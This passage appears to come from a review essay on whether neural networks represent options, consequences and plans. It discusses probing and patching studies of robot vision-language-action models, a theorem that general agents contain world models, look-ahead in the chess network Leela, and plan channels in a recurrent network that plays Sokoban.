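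This experiment is close to the one Ward's standard requires. Activity directed at getting hold of the toy should have produced a different movement once the toy had moved. The copied activity produced the same movement, so it looks more like one of her triggers. But the last two layers are one step from the motor command, so replacing them may be little different from replacing the command itself. Without the copied activity, the same model successfully reached for the moved object, so something earlier in the network must track where objects are.

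The choice of goal also seems to happen earlier. Without an instruction, the models often failed. In four of the five models, Grant and colleagues could restore the right goal by editing the vision-language part's activations at the positions where the instruction would have been, but edits taken from the wrong task did not work.

Grant and colleagues also found that a model can contain information that has little effect on its behavior. Linear probes were more than 99% accurate at identifying which type of instruction a model had received. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. So even if a similar probe detected that an action was forbidden, the robot might still do it.

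### Affordances that designers put there

Some robot controllers represent affordances because somebody built them to. The simulated agent that Scholz and colleagues designed in 2022 has a transition model that predicts what each movement will do. One part of the network converts the view of the agent's immediate surroundings into a short code, and the transition model uses this code for its predictions. The agent imagines several sequences of movements and scores each by its *expected free energy*:

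EFE = predicted distance from the desired state + β × predicted uncertainty

The number β sets how strongly the agent avoids uncertain outcomes. The agent makes the first movement of the lowest-scoring sequence, then plans again. After training, the codes for different places formed a map of where movements had different effects, for example near obstacles. The agent could also navigate environments it had not trained in.

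This agent has all four components. It considers several sequences of movements, predicts their results, scores them and acts on the scores. A probe that found affordances in its codes would confirm that the design worked, but it would not show that networks learn affordances without being designed to. Scholz and colleagues built the codes into the agent and made planning depend on them, although training determined what the codes contained.

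The same caution applies to several vision-language-action models from 2026. *AffordanceVLA* has separate modules for which object to act on, where to touch it and how. *Afford-VLA* marks a region of the image and passes a compact description of it to the part that generates movements. Both use "affordance" more narrowly than Gibson did. The region that Afford-VLA marks depends on the instruction. If asked to pour the tea, it might mark the teapot's handle and not the cup beside it, although the robot could pick up either. The marked region is therefore closer to a selected target than to a set of available actions.

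Building in an affordance module also doesn't guarantee that the robot uses its output. *A²-VLA* (2026), which adapts robots to new tools, has one output layer for movements and another for affordances. Both layers take the same activations as input, but the movement layer doesn't receive the affordance prediction. Training the two together may well improve the shared activations, but the affordance output could still be wrong when the movement is right. Only an intervention on the shared activations would show whether the movement depends on the information used to predict affordances.

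### One scene, two bodies

Probing a network that controls only one body raises the same problem as probing one trained on an ordinary maze, where a move is available exactly when no wall blocks it. For a robot 40 cm wide, "I can get through" and "the gap is wider than 40 cm" are true in exactly the same situations. If the robot's width changes, one can be true while the other is false. None of the OpenVLA experiments described above varied the body, but such a test is easy to specify.

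Suppose one network controls two robots, and part of its input indicates which one it is currently controlling. The first robot is narrow and has wheels. The second is wide and has legs. They carry the same camera at the same height, and ahead of them is a narrow gap on one side and a high step on the other. Only the narrow robot fits through the gap, and only the legged robot can climb the step.

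| On the left | Body | Is going left available? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Narrow, with wheels | Yes |
| Gap | Wide, with legs | No |
| Step | Narrow, with wheels | No |
| Step | Wide, with legs | Yes |

If all four cases are equally common, a probe trained on the camera image alone can do no better than chance, because each image is labeled "yes" for one body and "no" for the other. When the body changes but the image doesn't, the output of a probe for the network's options should change, while the output of a probe for the gap itself should stay the same.

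A linear probe can also test whether the network has combined the scene with the body. If the network stores them separately, the probe's score is one number for the scene plus another for the body, plus a constant. The scores for the first and last rows then add up to the same total as the scores for the middle two. The first and last therefore can't both be positive while the middle two are both negative, so the probe must get at least one row wrong. If it gets all four right, the network has combined the two. An untrained network might combine them to some extent by accident, so the researcher would still need one as a baseline.

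A researcher could test whether the network uses the decoded options by patching in activations from a run with the other body. If it does, the narrow robot should head for the step and get stuck at the bottom. If the robot still goes through the gap, the decoded options probably don't guide its movement, or the patch missed another copy of the information.

Collecting labels for more than one body is already practical. In *Embodiment Matters*, Wright, Kemmeren and colleagues investigate how affordances differ between humans and robots, and automatically generate labels for a robot arm. Changing the tool could serve the same purpose as changing the body, since an arm holding a hook can reach things that an arm holding a sponge cannot.

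A network trained to predict videos of both robots could pass the probing part of this test without controlling either. To test whether the network distinguishes its own options from another robot's, the researcher could put the legged robot in view of the narrow robot's camera. If the network makes this distinction, separate probes should show that it represents the legged robot as able to go over the step and the narrow robot as unable to.

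## Predicting what each action would do

A robot that represents both a gap and a step as passable can't choose between them by their consequences unless it also represents where each one leads. To do that, it needs a transition model that covers both the action it takes and the one it rejects. There is a mathematical argument that sufficiently capable agents must have learned such a model, as well as experimental evidence from a chess network.

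### A theorem about agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can't achieve a wide range of goals without learning how its world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that an intelligent agent could just react to what it perceives, because the world is its own best model.

The environment has a finite number of states, and its rules don't change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a.

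The agent receives a goal and the history so far, then picks an action deterministically. A goal can have several steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of steps is its *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might succeed by either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

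According to the theorem, anyone who can observe what such an agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a command to move left works with probability 0.8, as in Schwarz's robot example, and the agent's failure rate is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate of that probability is within 0.19 of the true value, and at depth 101 it is within 0.06. Greater depth can make up for poor performance, so an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate would also give an estimate within 0.06 at depth 901.

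The proof works by making the agent bet on its own success. To find out how often the command to move left works in state s, a researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- take action A now, then try the command ten times in s and succeed at most k times
- take action B now, then try the command ten times in s and succeed more than k times.

The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. If k is 7, the probability of at most seven successes is 0.32 and the probability of more than seven is 0.68, so a perfect agent takes action B. If k is 8, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it takes action A. The switch at 8 shows that the command works about eight times in ten. An agent with a failure rate of 0.6 could switch anywhere from 7 to 9, but with more attempts this range shrinks as a proportion of the total. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome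 gives the whole transition model, including the effects of actions the agent normally avoids, because the goal requires it to try them.

The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. To choose perfectly, such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal. It would make the same choice whether left and right succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from this agent's choices, even if it is perfect. Its choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1, because if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good.

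*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions: that the agent never randomises and that it sees the full state. An agent could try to hide what it has learned by randomising between A and B. But if its failure rate is 0.1, it has to take the action for the likelier alternative more than half the time once that alternative's probability exceeds about 0.56. A researcher can therefore still estimate where the agent's preference switches, but less accurately.

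### Recoverable doesn't mean readable

The theorem would apply to an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history. A researcher could see that the listed action switches from B to A between k = 7 and k = 8, and infer that the command works about 80% of the time. No single entry contains that probability. The researcher could recover the transition model from the whole table, even though the table doesn't use a model to choose actions. Richens and colleagues similarly say that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its model to plan.

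Real networks are far too small to store such a table, so they have to compress it, and learning a transition model would be an efficient way to do so. But the theorem doesn't determine what form the compressed information takes. Richens and colleagues argue that the model must be encoded in the activations, because the policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together, but on any one run the network only has to produce one action. With k = 7, it could output B even if no probe could decode 0.8 from its activations.

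A probe could also find an accurate transition model in an agent that plans badly with it. The theorem would fail in this case because the agent's poor performance would hide the model.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. When it queried agents trained on 500 random steps with goals of depth 50, the transition probabilities it inferred were wrong by 0.157 on average. With 10,000 training steps, the error fell to 0.034. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. But these agents planned with an explicit transition model that was hidden from the procedure, so the experiment shows that an existing model can be recovered from behaviour, not that a model-free network would develop one.

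The theorem also doesn't apply to a network with a single goal, such as winning at chess. We have to test experimentally whether such a network predicts the results of its moves.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass from input to output, so any looking ahead must happen in its activations. A slightly smaller version of the network, also playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

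The network is a transformer with 15 layers, and at each layer it has a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store information about a future move at the squares involved in that move.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used positions where looking ahead was likely to matter. It started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. It kept a puzzle only if a much smaller network gave each of the winning player's moves at most 10% probability, Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and the smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles were left. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 (the 1st move), Black's pawn has to capture it (the 2nd), and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate (the 3rd).

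For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move according to Leela but barely affected the small network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original board and patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gave it.

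In layer 10, patching the square where the 3rd move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, had an average effect of 0.55. In the example, what Leela stored at h4, where the rook would land two moves later, strongly affected whether it moved the knight now.

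### Which parts of the network carry the information

A transformer moves information between positions through *attention heads*. Each head computes how much information every position should take from every other, which for a chessboard means 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. Jenner and colleagues found that one head in layer 12, L12H12, often moved information from the landing square of the 3rd move to the landing square of the 1st. Setting the one number that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

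The researchers identified 22 other heads that linked squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move put a rook on h4, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook had come from. Leela could still represent the rook move but not, presumably, what the rook would attack from h4. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

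Finally, they trained a probe to predict the 3rd move from Leela's activations. It scored pairs of squares, first to find where the move would land and then to find where the piece would come from. It predicted the landing square correctly in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear continuation.

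The probe decodes only a later action. The piece-movement heads are better evidence that Leela represents consequences, because blocking them disrupts information about what the 3rd move would achieve. Evidence about the opponent's reply is weaker. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes could decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares those moves landed on had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares the player used. In many of the puzzles, the reply is a forced capture, so the network may have little need to compute it.

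Cruz also extended the experiments to the 5th and 7th moves. Patching the landing square of the 5th move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The effect was small for the 7th move, which seemed to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

### Moves that Leela doesn't play

Jenner and colleagues tested only the line of play that Leela chose. A network that chooses by comparing consequences would also have to represent what follows the moves it rejects.

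Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how play would continue after either. Only about 600 of the four million puzzles on Lichess met all his conditions. He then damaged the squares of one line at a time by patching them. Damaging the square where the second line's first move would land made Leela more likely to choose the first line, and vice versa. Damaging the square of the second line's third move often had the same effect. L12H12 seemed to process the two lines separately, moving information from each line's third move to its first.

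This suggests that Leela represents a continuation for each of the two moves and that each continuation supports its own first move. It doesn't show that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so weakening one line raises the probability of the other move. The result also concerns only pairs of moves that Leela rates about equally. Leela might represent no continuation at all for the dozens of moves it rates as hopeless, just as a tree search may be designed to skip them.

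In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke Leela's computation into simpler components and also reported that it reasons in parallel. They relate this to the design of the output, which scores each move from the activations at its start and end squares. This design could make a network more likely to work on several moves at once and compare them only at the end.

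The clearest evidence about rejected moves comes from puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found which move Leela would choose at each layer by switching off all the later ones. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the complete network chose a different one. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

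They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles. The landing square of the winning line's 3rd move still had an unusually large effect, and L12H12 still carried information from it to the 1st move. A probe could decode the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. So Leela represented the continuation of a move that it did not play.

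The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favoured safe play, which is sensible in most positions. To test this, they steered the activations so that Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

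The earlier layers favour aggressive moves, and the network plays much worse without its final layer, so the earlier layers might just favour sacrifices and sometimes pick the right one by luck. But the experiments on L12H12 suggest that looking ahead contributed to at least some of the solutions. Among puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the final layer, setting the one number in L12H12 to zero made that move lose first place in 30% of cases.

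The forgotten puzzles are useful for detecting goal-directedness because they separate the consequences a network represents from the action it takes, as a test for rejected options must. But they also show that finding a winning continuation in the activations is not enough to predict what the network will do, even if that continuation is shown to affect the output.

### Has Leela compressed past searches?

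The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the results of tree searches that used an earlier version of Leela. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes similar training for a newer Leela network, which was rewarded for matching how often a search had explored each move. A rival interpretation is therefore that Leela recognises patterns associated with good moves in past searches, and doesn't search or look ahead itself.

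In the simplest version of this interpretation, the network links patterns on the current board directly to moves. For instance, putting a knight on g6 is often good when Black's king is in the corner, a bishop covers its escape square, and a rook can reach the h-file. A network that used only such rules would not need to represent the rook's later move, so the experiments count against this version.

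Leela might still be using a more sophisticated kind of pattern matching. It might have learned whole tactical sequences, each with an opening sacrifice and a follow-up. When it recognised one, the 3rd move would appear in the activations as part of the pattern. A probe could decode that move, and damaging the activations at the move's square would make the pattern harder to recognise. Cruz says his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

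The distinction between learned patterns and calculation may not be sharp. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for one corner of the board, then for its mirror image, then for any position where a pawn can't safely leave its file. With enough generalisation, its "patterns" start to look like a method of calculating. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural*, one commenter says it is unclear what it would mean to put Leela in either category, and defends a narrower claim, that Leela's computation has a particular structure.

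Even so, unfamiliar positions could help show where a model falls in this range, because a general method for predicting consequences should still work there, while stored sequences should work less well. There is already some evidence of generality. According to Cruz, L12H12 responds to the same relationship between squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Sandmann and colleagues think the forgotten puzzles most likely never occurred in training, which would rule out memorised positions but not general patterns.

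In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a different chess network on positions very unlike its training data. The network consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. These results concern only its behaviour, so they don't show whether it looked ahead. Researchers could test this better by training a probe for the 3rd move on ordinary puzzles, then applying it to short tactics in positions that normal games never produce, such as a board with seven knights. If the probe still worked and the piece-movement heads still mattered, stored sequences would be a much less plausible explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because strange inputs might also disrupt a network that calculates.

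Another test would replace a consequence instead of damaging it. Suppose the 3rd move in one puzzle wins a pawn. Researchers could replace the activations at that move's landing square with activations from an unrelated puzzle in which a move to the same square wins a queen. If Leela evaluates the 1st move by what follows it, the patch should make the 1st move more likely. If Leela is recognising a stored sequence, the mismatched ending should make the 1st move less likely, however good that ending is. The published patching experiments can't distinguish these explanations, since they mostly measure what happens when information about a line is lost.

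Such a test would need controls. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a probe that detected pinned pieces in another chess network, meaning pieces that can't move without exposing their own king. Changing the activations along the probe's direction altered the network's evaluation of positions. But control experiments, including one with a "placebo" direction for a broader concept, weakened the case that the effect was specific to pins. The queen experiment would need a similar control, in which researchers patch in activations from puzzles where the same piece lands on the same square but wins nothing.

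Whether a network has stored sequences of moves or learned a transition model matters for goal-directedness, because a network can use a transition model to work out what a move would lead to now, while a stored sequence only records what followed it in the past. Suppose a chess network sacrifices a knight to force checkmate. If an unusual piece on the far side of the board prevented the checkmate, a network with a good transition model should stop making the sacrifice, even if that piece never appeared there in any search in its training data. Researchers have reported a learned transition model in a network that plays Sokoban, where the consequences of a push are much easier to label than those of a chess move.

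## Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and floor until every box is on a target. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is therefore stuck there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved, even though the player can still move.

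Irreversible mistakes like this make the game a good test of planning. Suppose one box stands beside a target in the entrance to a long corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target brings an immediate reward but seals the second box inside the corridor. To solve the level, the player has to push the first box out of the way and go in.

### A network that improves with extra time

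Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in game model or search procedure. They trained it by reward alone. It gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

The network is a *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC. Its memory carries activations from one step of the game to the next and has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The usual version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*.

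After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had not seen. Another network, with a built-in mechanism for predicting the results of its actions, solved 84%. The DRC also performed well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained with only four.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They looked for a network that generalised to new situations, learned from little data and did better with more time. To test the effect of extra time, they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, even though it had received no new information about them.

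In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and investigated why extra thinking time helps. On levels that the network could solve with six steps of thinking time but not without, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking time.

They also noticed that the player sometimes "paced", walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward. Most of this pacing began in the first five steps of a level, and giving the player six steps of thinking time eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with the same number of steps standing still, the player then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The pacing seems to have served mainly to gain time.

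None of this shows what the network does with the time. It might be working out future moves, or extracting more complicated patterns from the board without representing any future moves.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to settle this by looking inside a DRC. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say that a network is planning if it:

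1. forms plans
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences
3. is influenced by them when it acts.

This definition requires only that the network predict consequences somehow, whereas many older ones require an explicit model of the environment. It also doesn't require the network to hold several plans at once, so a network that formed one plan, found a fault in it and repaired it could meet all three conditions.

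What happens on a square in Sokoban depends mostly on the squares next to it, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They probed for two things:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the player will step onto this square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- *Box push direction*: whether the player will push a box off this square later in the level and, if so, in which direction the next box will go.

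Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the labels by letting the network finish the level and recording what it did.

Their main probes, called *1x1 probes*, predict the label of a square from the 32 numbers that one layer stores there. Each probe has only 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five possible labels. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000 from different levels. Most squares have the label "never", so they scored the probes by macro F1.

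The probes did far better than baseline probes of the raw observation, which at a single square shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the player. Larger probes, which also took in the eight neighbouring squares, improved the baseline a lot but hardly improved the results for the network's activations. The network had apparently already combined the relevant information at each square.

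When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap or mistake. These paths are more informative than the scores alone because the probe can't have joined the arrows itself. A 1x1 probe classifies each square separately, without access to its answers for neighbouring squares.

### Plans that change before the player moves

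Evidence for the second condition, evaluation, comes mainly from how the arrows change from tick to tick. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. This route could not work, because once the box was in the corridor, the player could not get to its left side to push it right. Over the next few ticks, arrows along a longer route replaced these. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the arrows soon led the other box elsewhere.

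These examples suggest that the network detects faults in its plans. But Bush and colleagues give five examples of each pattern, mostly in levels they designed for the purpose, and don't report how often the network abandons a bad route or keeps one.

They also measured how plans develop when the network has extra time. They made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. Over 1,000 episodes, the macro F1, which measures how well the decoded plan matches what the player later does, rose over these ticks. The rise therefore shows that the network settles on a plan, though the plan could still be a bad one.

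Levels with a corridor like the one described above give better evidence that the plans improve. Bush and colleagues made 80 of these levels for each of four corridor lengths. The network solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without extra thinking time, but it needed three steps of thinking time to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor.

The timing alone is weak evidence, because any network that passes information mainly between neighbouring squares will take longer to respond to something further away. The decoded plans are stronger evidence. At first, the plan was for the player to push the nearby box straight onto the target. Meanwhile, a separate path grew backwards from the box at the far end of the corridor. When this path reached the entrance, the planned first push changed to one that moved the nearby box out of the way.

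Other plans grew forwards from boxes, and several could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, which searches from the start and the goal at the same time until the two paths meet.

### Steering the player onto a longer route

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues steered the network during play by adding the probe's vector for a value, such as "left" or "never", to the numbers one layer stored at a square. They did this in two sets of 200 levels. In the first, the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. In the second, it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without steering, the network chose the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the player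 or the box had set off along it. They counted a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Player's path: probe vectors | Player's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
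| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path can make the network less likely to use it. Their success also varied widely from one set to another. The probe vectors were much more reliable than the random ones for the player's path. For the box's route, the difference in the first layer was smaller.

When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the player's path than for the box's route. Much of the effect on the player therefore came from blocking the short path rather than from directing the player along the long one. Blocking a path this way is close to removing an option, but the "never" vector represents any square the player won't use, whatever the reason, and the network learned no separate label for squares the player can't use.

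Another experiment used 200 corridor levels, none of which the network could solve without extra time. In one version, the researchers added a vector at the corridor's entrance to represent the player stepping in later, and changed nothing at the square where the nearby box stood. When they did this in the second layer, the player usually pushed the box aside and solved the level. Changing the representation of a later action thus changed the player's first push, as we would expect if the network chose that push partly for what it would allow or prevent.

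Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, in which they tried to change single moves at about 24,000 points in difficult levels from a standard collection. Steering a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time on average, or 82.5% if success meant that any of the three alternative directions worked. For the player's direction, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

The two sets of results differ partly because Bush and colleagues used levels with a second workable route and intervened on several squares at once. In the harder levels, an arbitrary change of direction often makes the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network tended to resist changes that would obviously get a box stuck, and usually returned to a better plan once they stopped intervening. They also changed only one square, so the activations elsewhere on the board still represented the old plan.

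Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes decoded plans from a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given thinking time. We would expect this if the network used the time to improve its plans, although many abilities improve together early in training.

### Reading the plan without a probe

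Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is one of these numbers across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all and called 59 of them *path channels*. In 20 of these, a high value at a square meant that a box there would later move in one particular direction. Another ten did the same for the player's moves, and the other 29 combined several directions.

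Some path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later moves. This allows the network to store two plans for one square. If it plans to push one box rightward through a square and later push another downward through it, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over.

To check that these channels store the plan, the researchers erased what each had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Some of this difference could come from there being more path channels, but erasing a random 37 path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

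They then edited channels to make the player take a different action, using 10,000 moments from ordinary play:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Channels for the immediate next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |

The player's channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. The near-perfect scores for the next action are the least informative about planning, because those channels feed the output almost directly.

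The box channels slightly outperformed the 2024 probe for box directions, at 86.3% against 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes give some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well but work poorly for steering.

### Weights that encode the result of a push

Because the plan is in identifiable channels, the researchers could study the weights that build it. The network updates each square using small grids of weights called *kernels*. Some kernels start a path beside a box or a target. Others, the *plan-extension kernels*, make the path longer. If the "push right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel adds activity to the same channel one square further right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel extends a path from the target towards the box. The kernels that let a path turn a corner are weaker,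 so paths tend to continue straight until something stops them.

These kernels are part of a transition model, because they encode how each push changes a box's position. They are stronger evidence of such a model than a successful probe would be, since the same weights apply at every square, including squares where the player never makes that push. The chess experiments could not rule out that Leela had stored whole tactical sequences, but the Sokoban network assembles its paths from single steps.

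Knowing how the kernels worked also let the researchers repair a failure on boards much larger than the ones in training, where activity faded as paths grew longer. (The network could play on these boards only after researchers had replaced its output stage with a simpler one.) Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 increased the width of the zigzag mazes the network could solve from 15 squares to 25.

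Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity in the path channels. The kernels spread this back along the path, just as they spread positive activity, and so erase the steps that led to the dead end. In one large level, a path ran into a wall, its last section faded and a different branch grew from an earlier junction. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, this intervention stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading 85.1% of the time for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Bush and colleagues had given examples of abandoned routes, but without this kind of quantitative evidence.

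### When two routes compete

If a box can go down and then right, or right and then down, both paths may grow at the same time. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, and each tends to reinforce itself, so a small initial difference can determine which path remains.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how. Let D and R be the activity for "down" and "right" at the box's square, and suppose that each update follows the rule

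D′ = 1.5 × D − 0.8 × R
R′ = 1.5 × R − 0.8 × D

| Update | D | R |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.14 |

"Down" starts only slightly ahead, but after three updates "right" has become negative. The real network's updates are non-linear and more complicated, but Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same general pattern in a level they built with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, and one suppressed the other within about two steps of the game. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

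The activity in the path channels therefore works somewhat like a score, but it doesn't measure how long a route is, even though every step reduces the reward. The network normally takes the shorter route because it is the first to connect the box to the target. To show this, the researchers gave the network a head start on two routes, 13 and 7 squares long, so that each was two squares from completion, and the network chose the longer one.

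### How the network compares with the four components

The evidence that the network represents its options is the weakest. Both concepts that Bush and colleagues probed for describe what the player will do, so a push that is possible but never happens gets the same label, "never", as a push into a wall. Rejected options appear only in passing, as routes that the network starts to plan and then drops, or as the route it doesn't choose in a level with two good ones.

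The network also may not keep track of all its options. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three out of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

A direct test would label every currently possible push. For a push to the right, the square to the right of the box must be free, and the player must be able to reach the square to the left. A probe would have to distinguish possible from impossible pushes among those the player never makes. The raw board around the box shows which squares are free, but often not whether the player can reach the square it must push from, so a small baseline probe should do poorly.

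The evidence that the network represents the consequences of actions is much better, at least for the movement of boxes. The plan-extension kernels alone don't explain how the network detects that a box would seal off a corridor. Bush and colleagues suspect that it checks for such conflicts in its second layer or between the second and third, because representing the player's later entry into the corridor worked well in the second layer.

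Whether the network evaluates its options depends on what counts as evaluation. It clearly removes routes that run into obstacles. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They later found competing routes, which partly revises that conclusion. The 2025 paper compares path activity to a value function and describes the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this activity "sort of a value function" in their slides about the same work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

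The more cautious description seems right. High activity at a square represents a future push and also makes that push more likely, much like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. Selection is the best-supported component, since editing the path channels changes what the player does, but it is hard to distinguish from evaluation because the network has no separate score for choosing between routes.

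### Other networks and other games

The DRC is unusually easy to study because its memory is laid out like the board. Researchers know where to look for information about a square and can naturally describe a step in the plan as an arrow on the board. This layout probably also helps the network plan. A similar memory network without it solved only 74% of levels in Guez and colleagues' comparison, and a simple network of that kind did not benefit from thinking time.

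Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, plan-extension kernels and competition between directions in four more DRCs, each trained from a different random starting point, so the method isn't an accident of one training run. But they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another.

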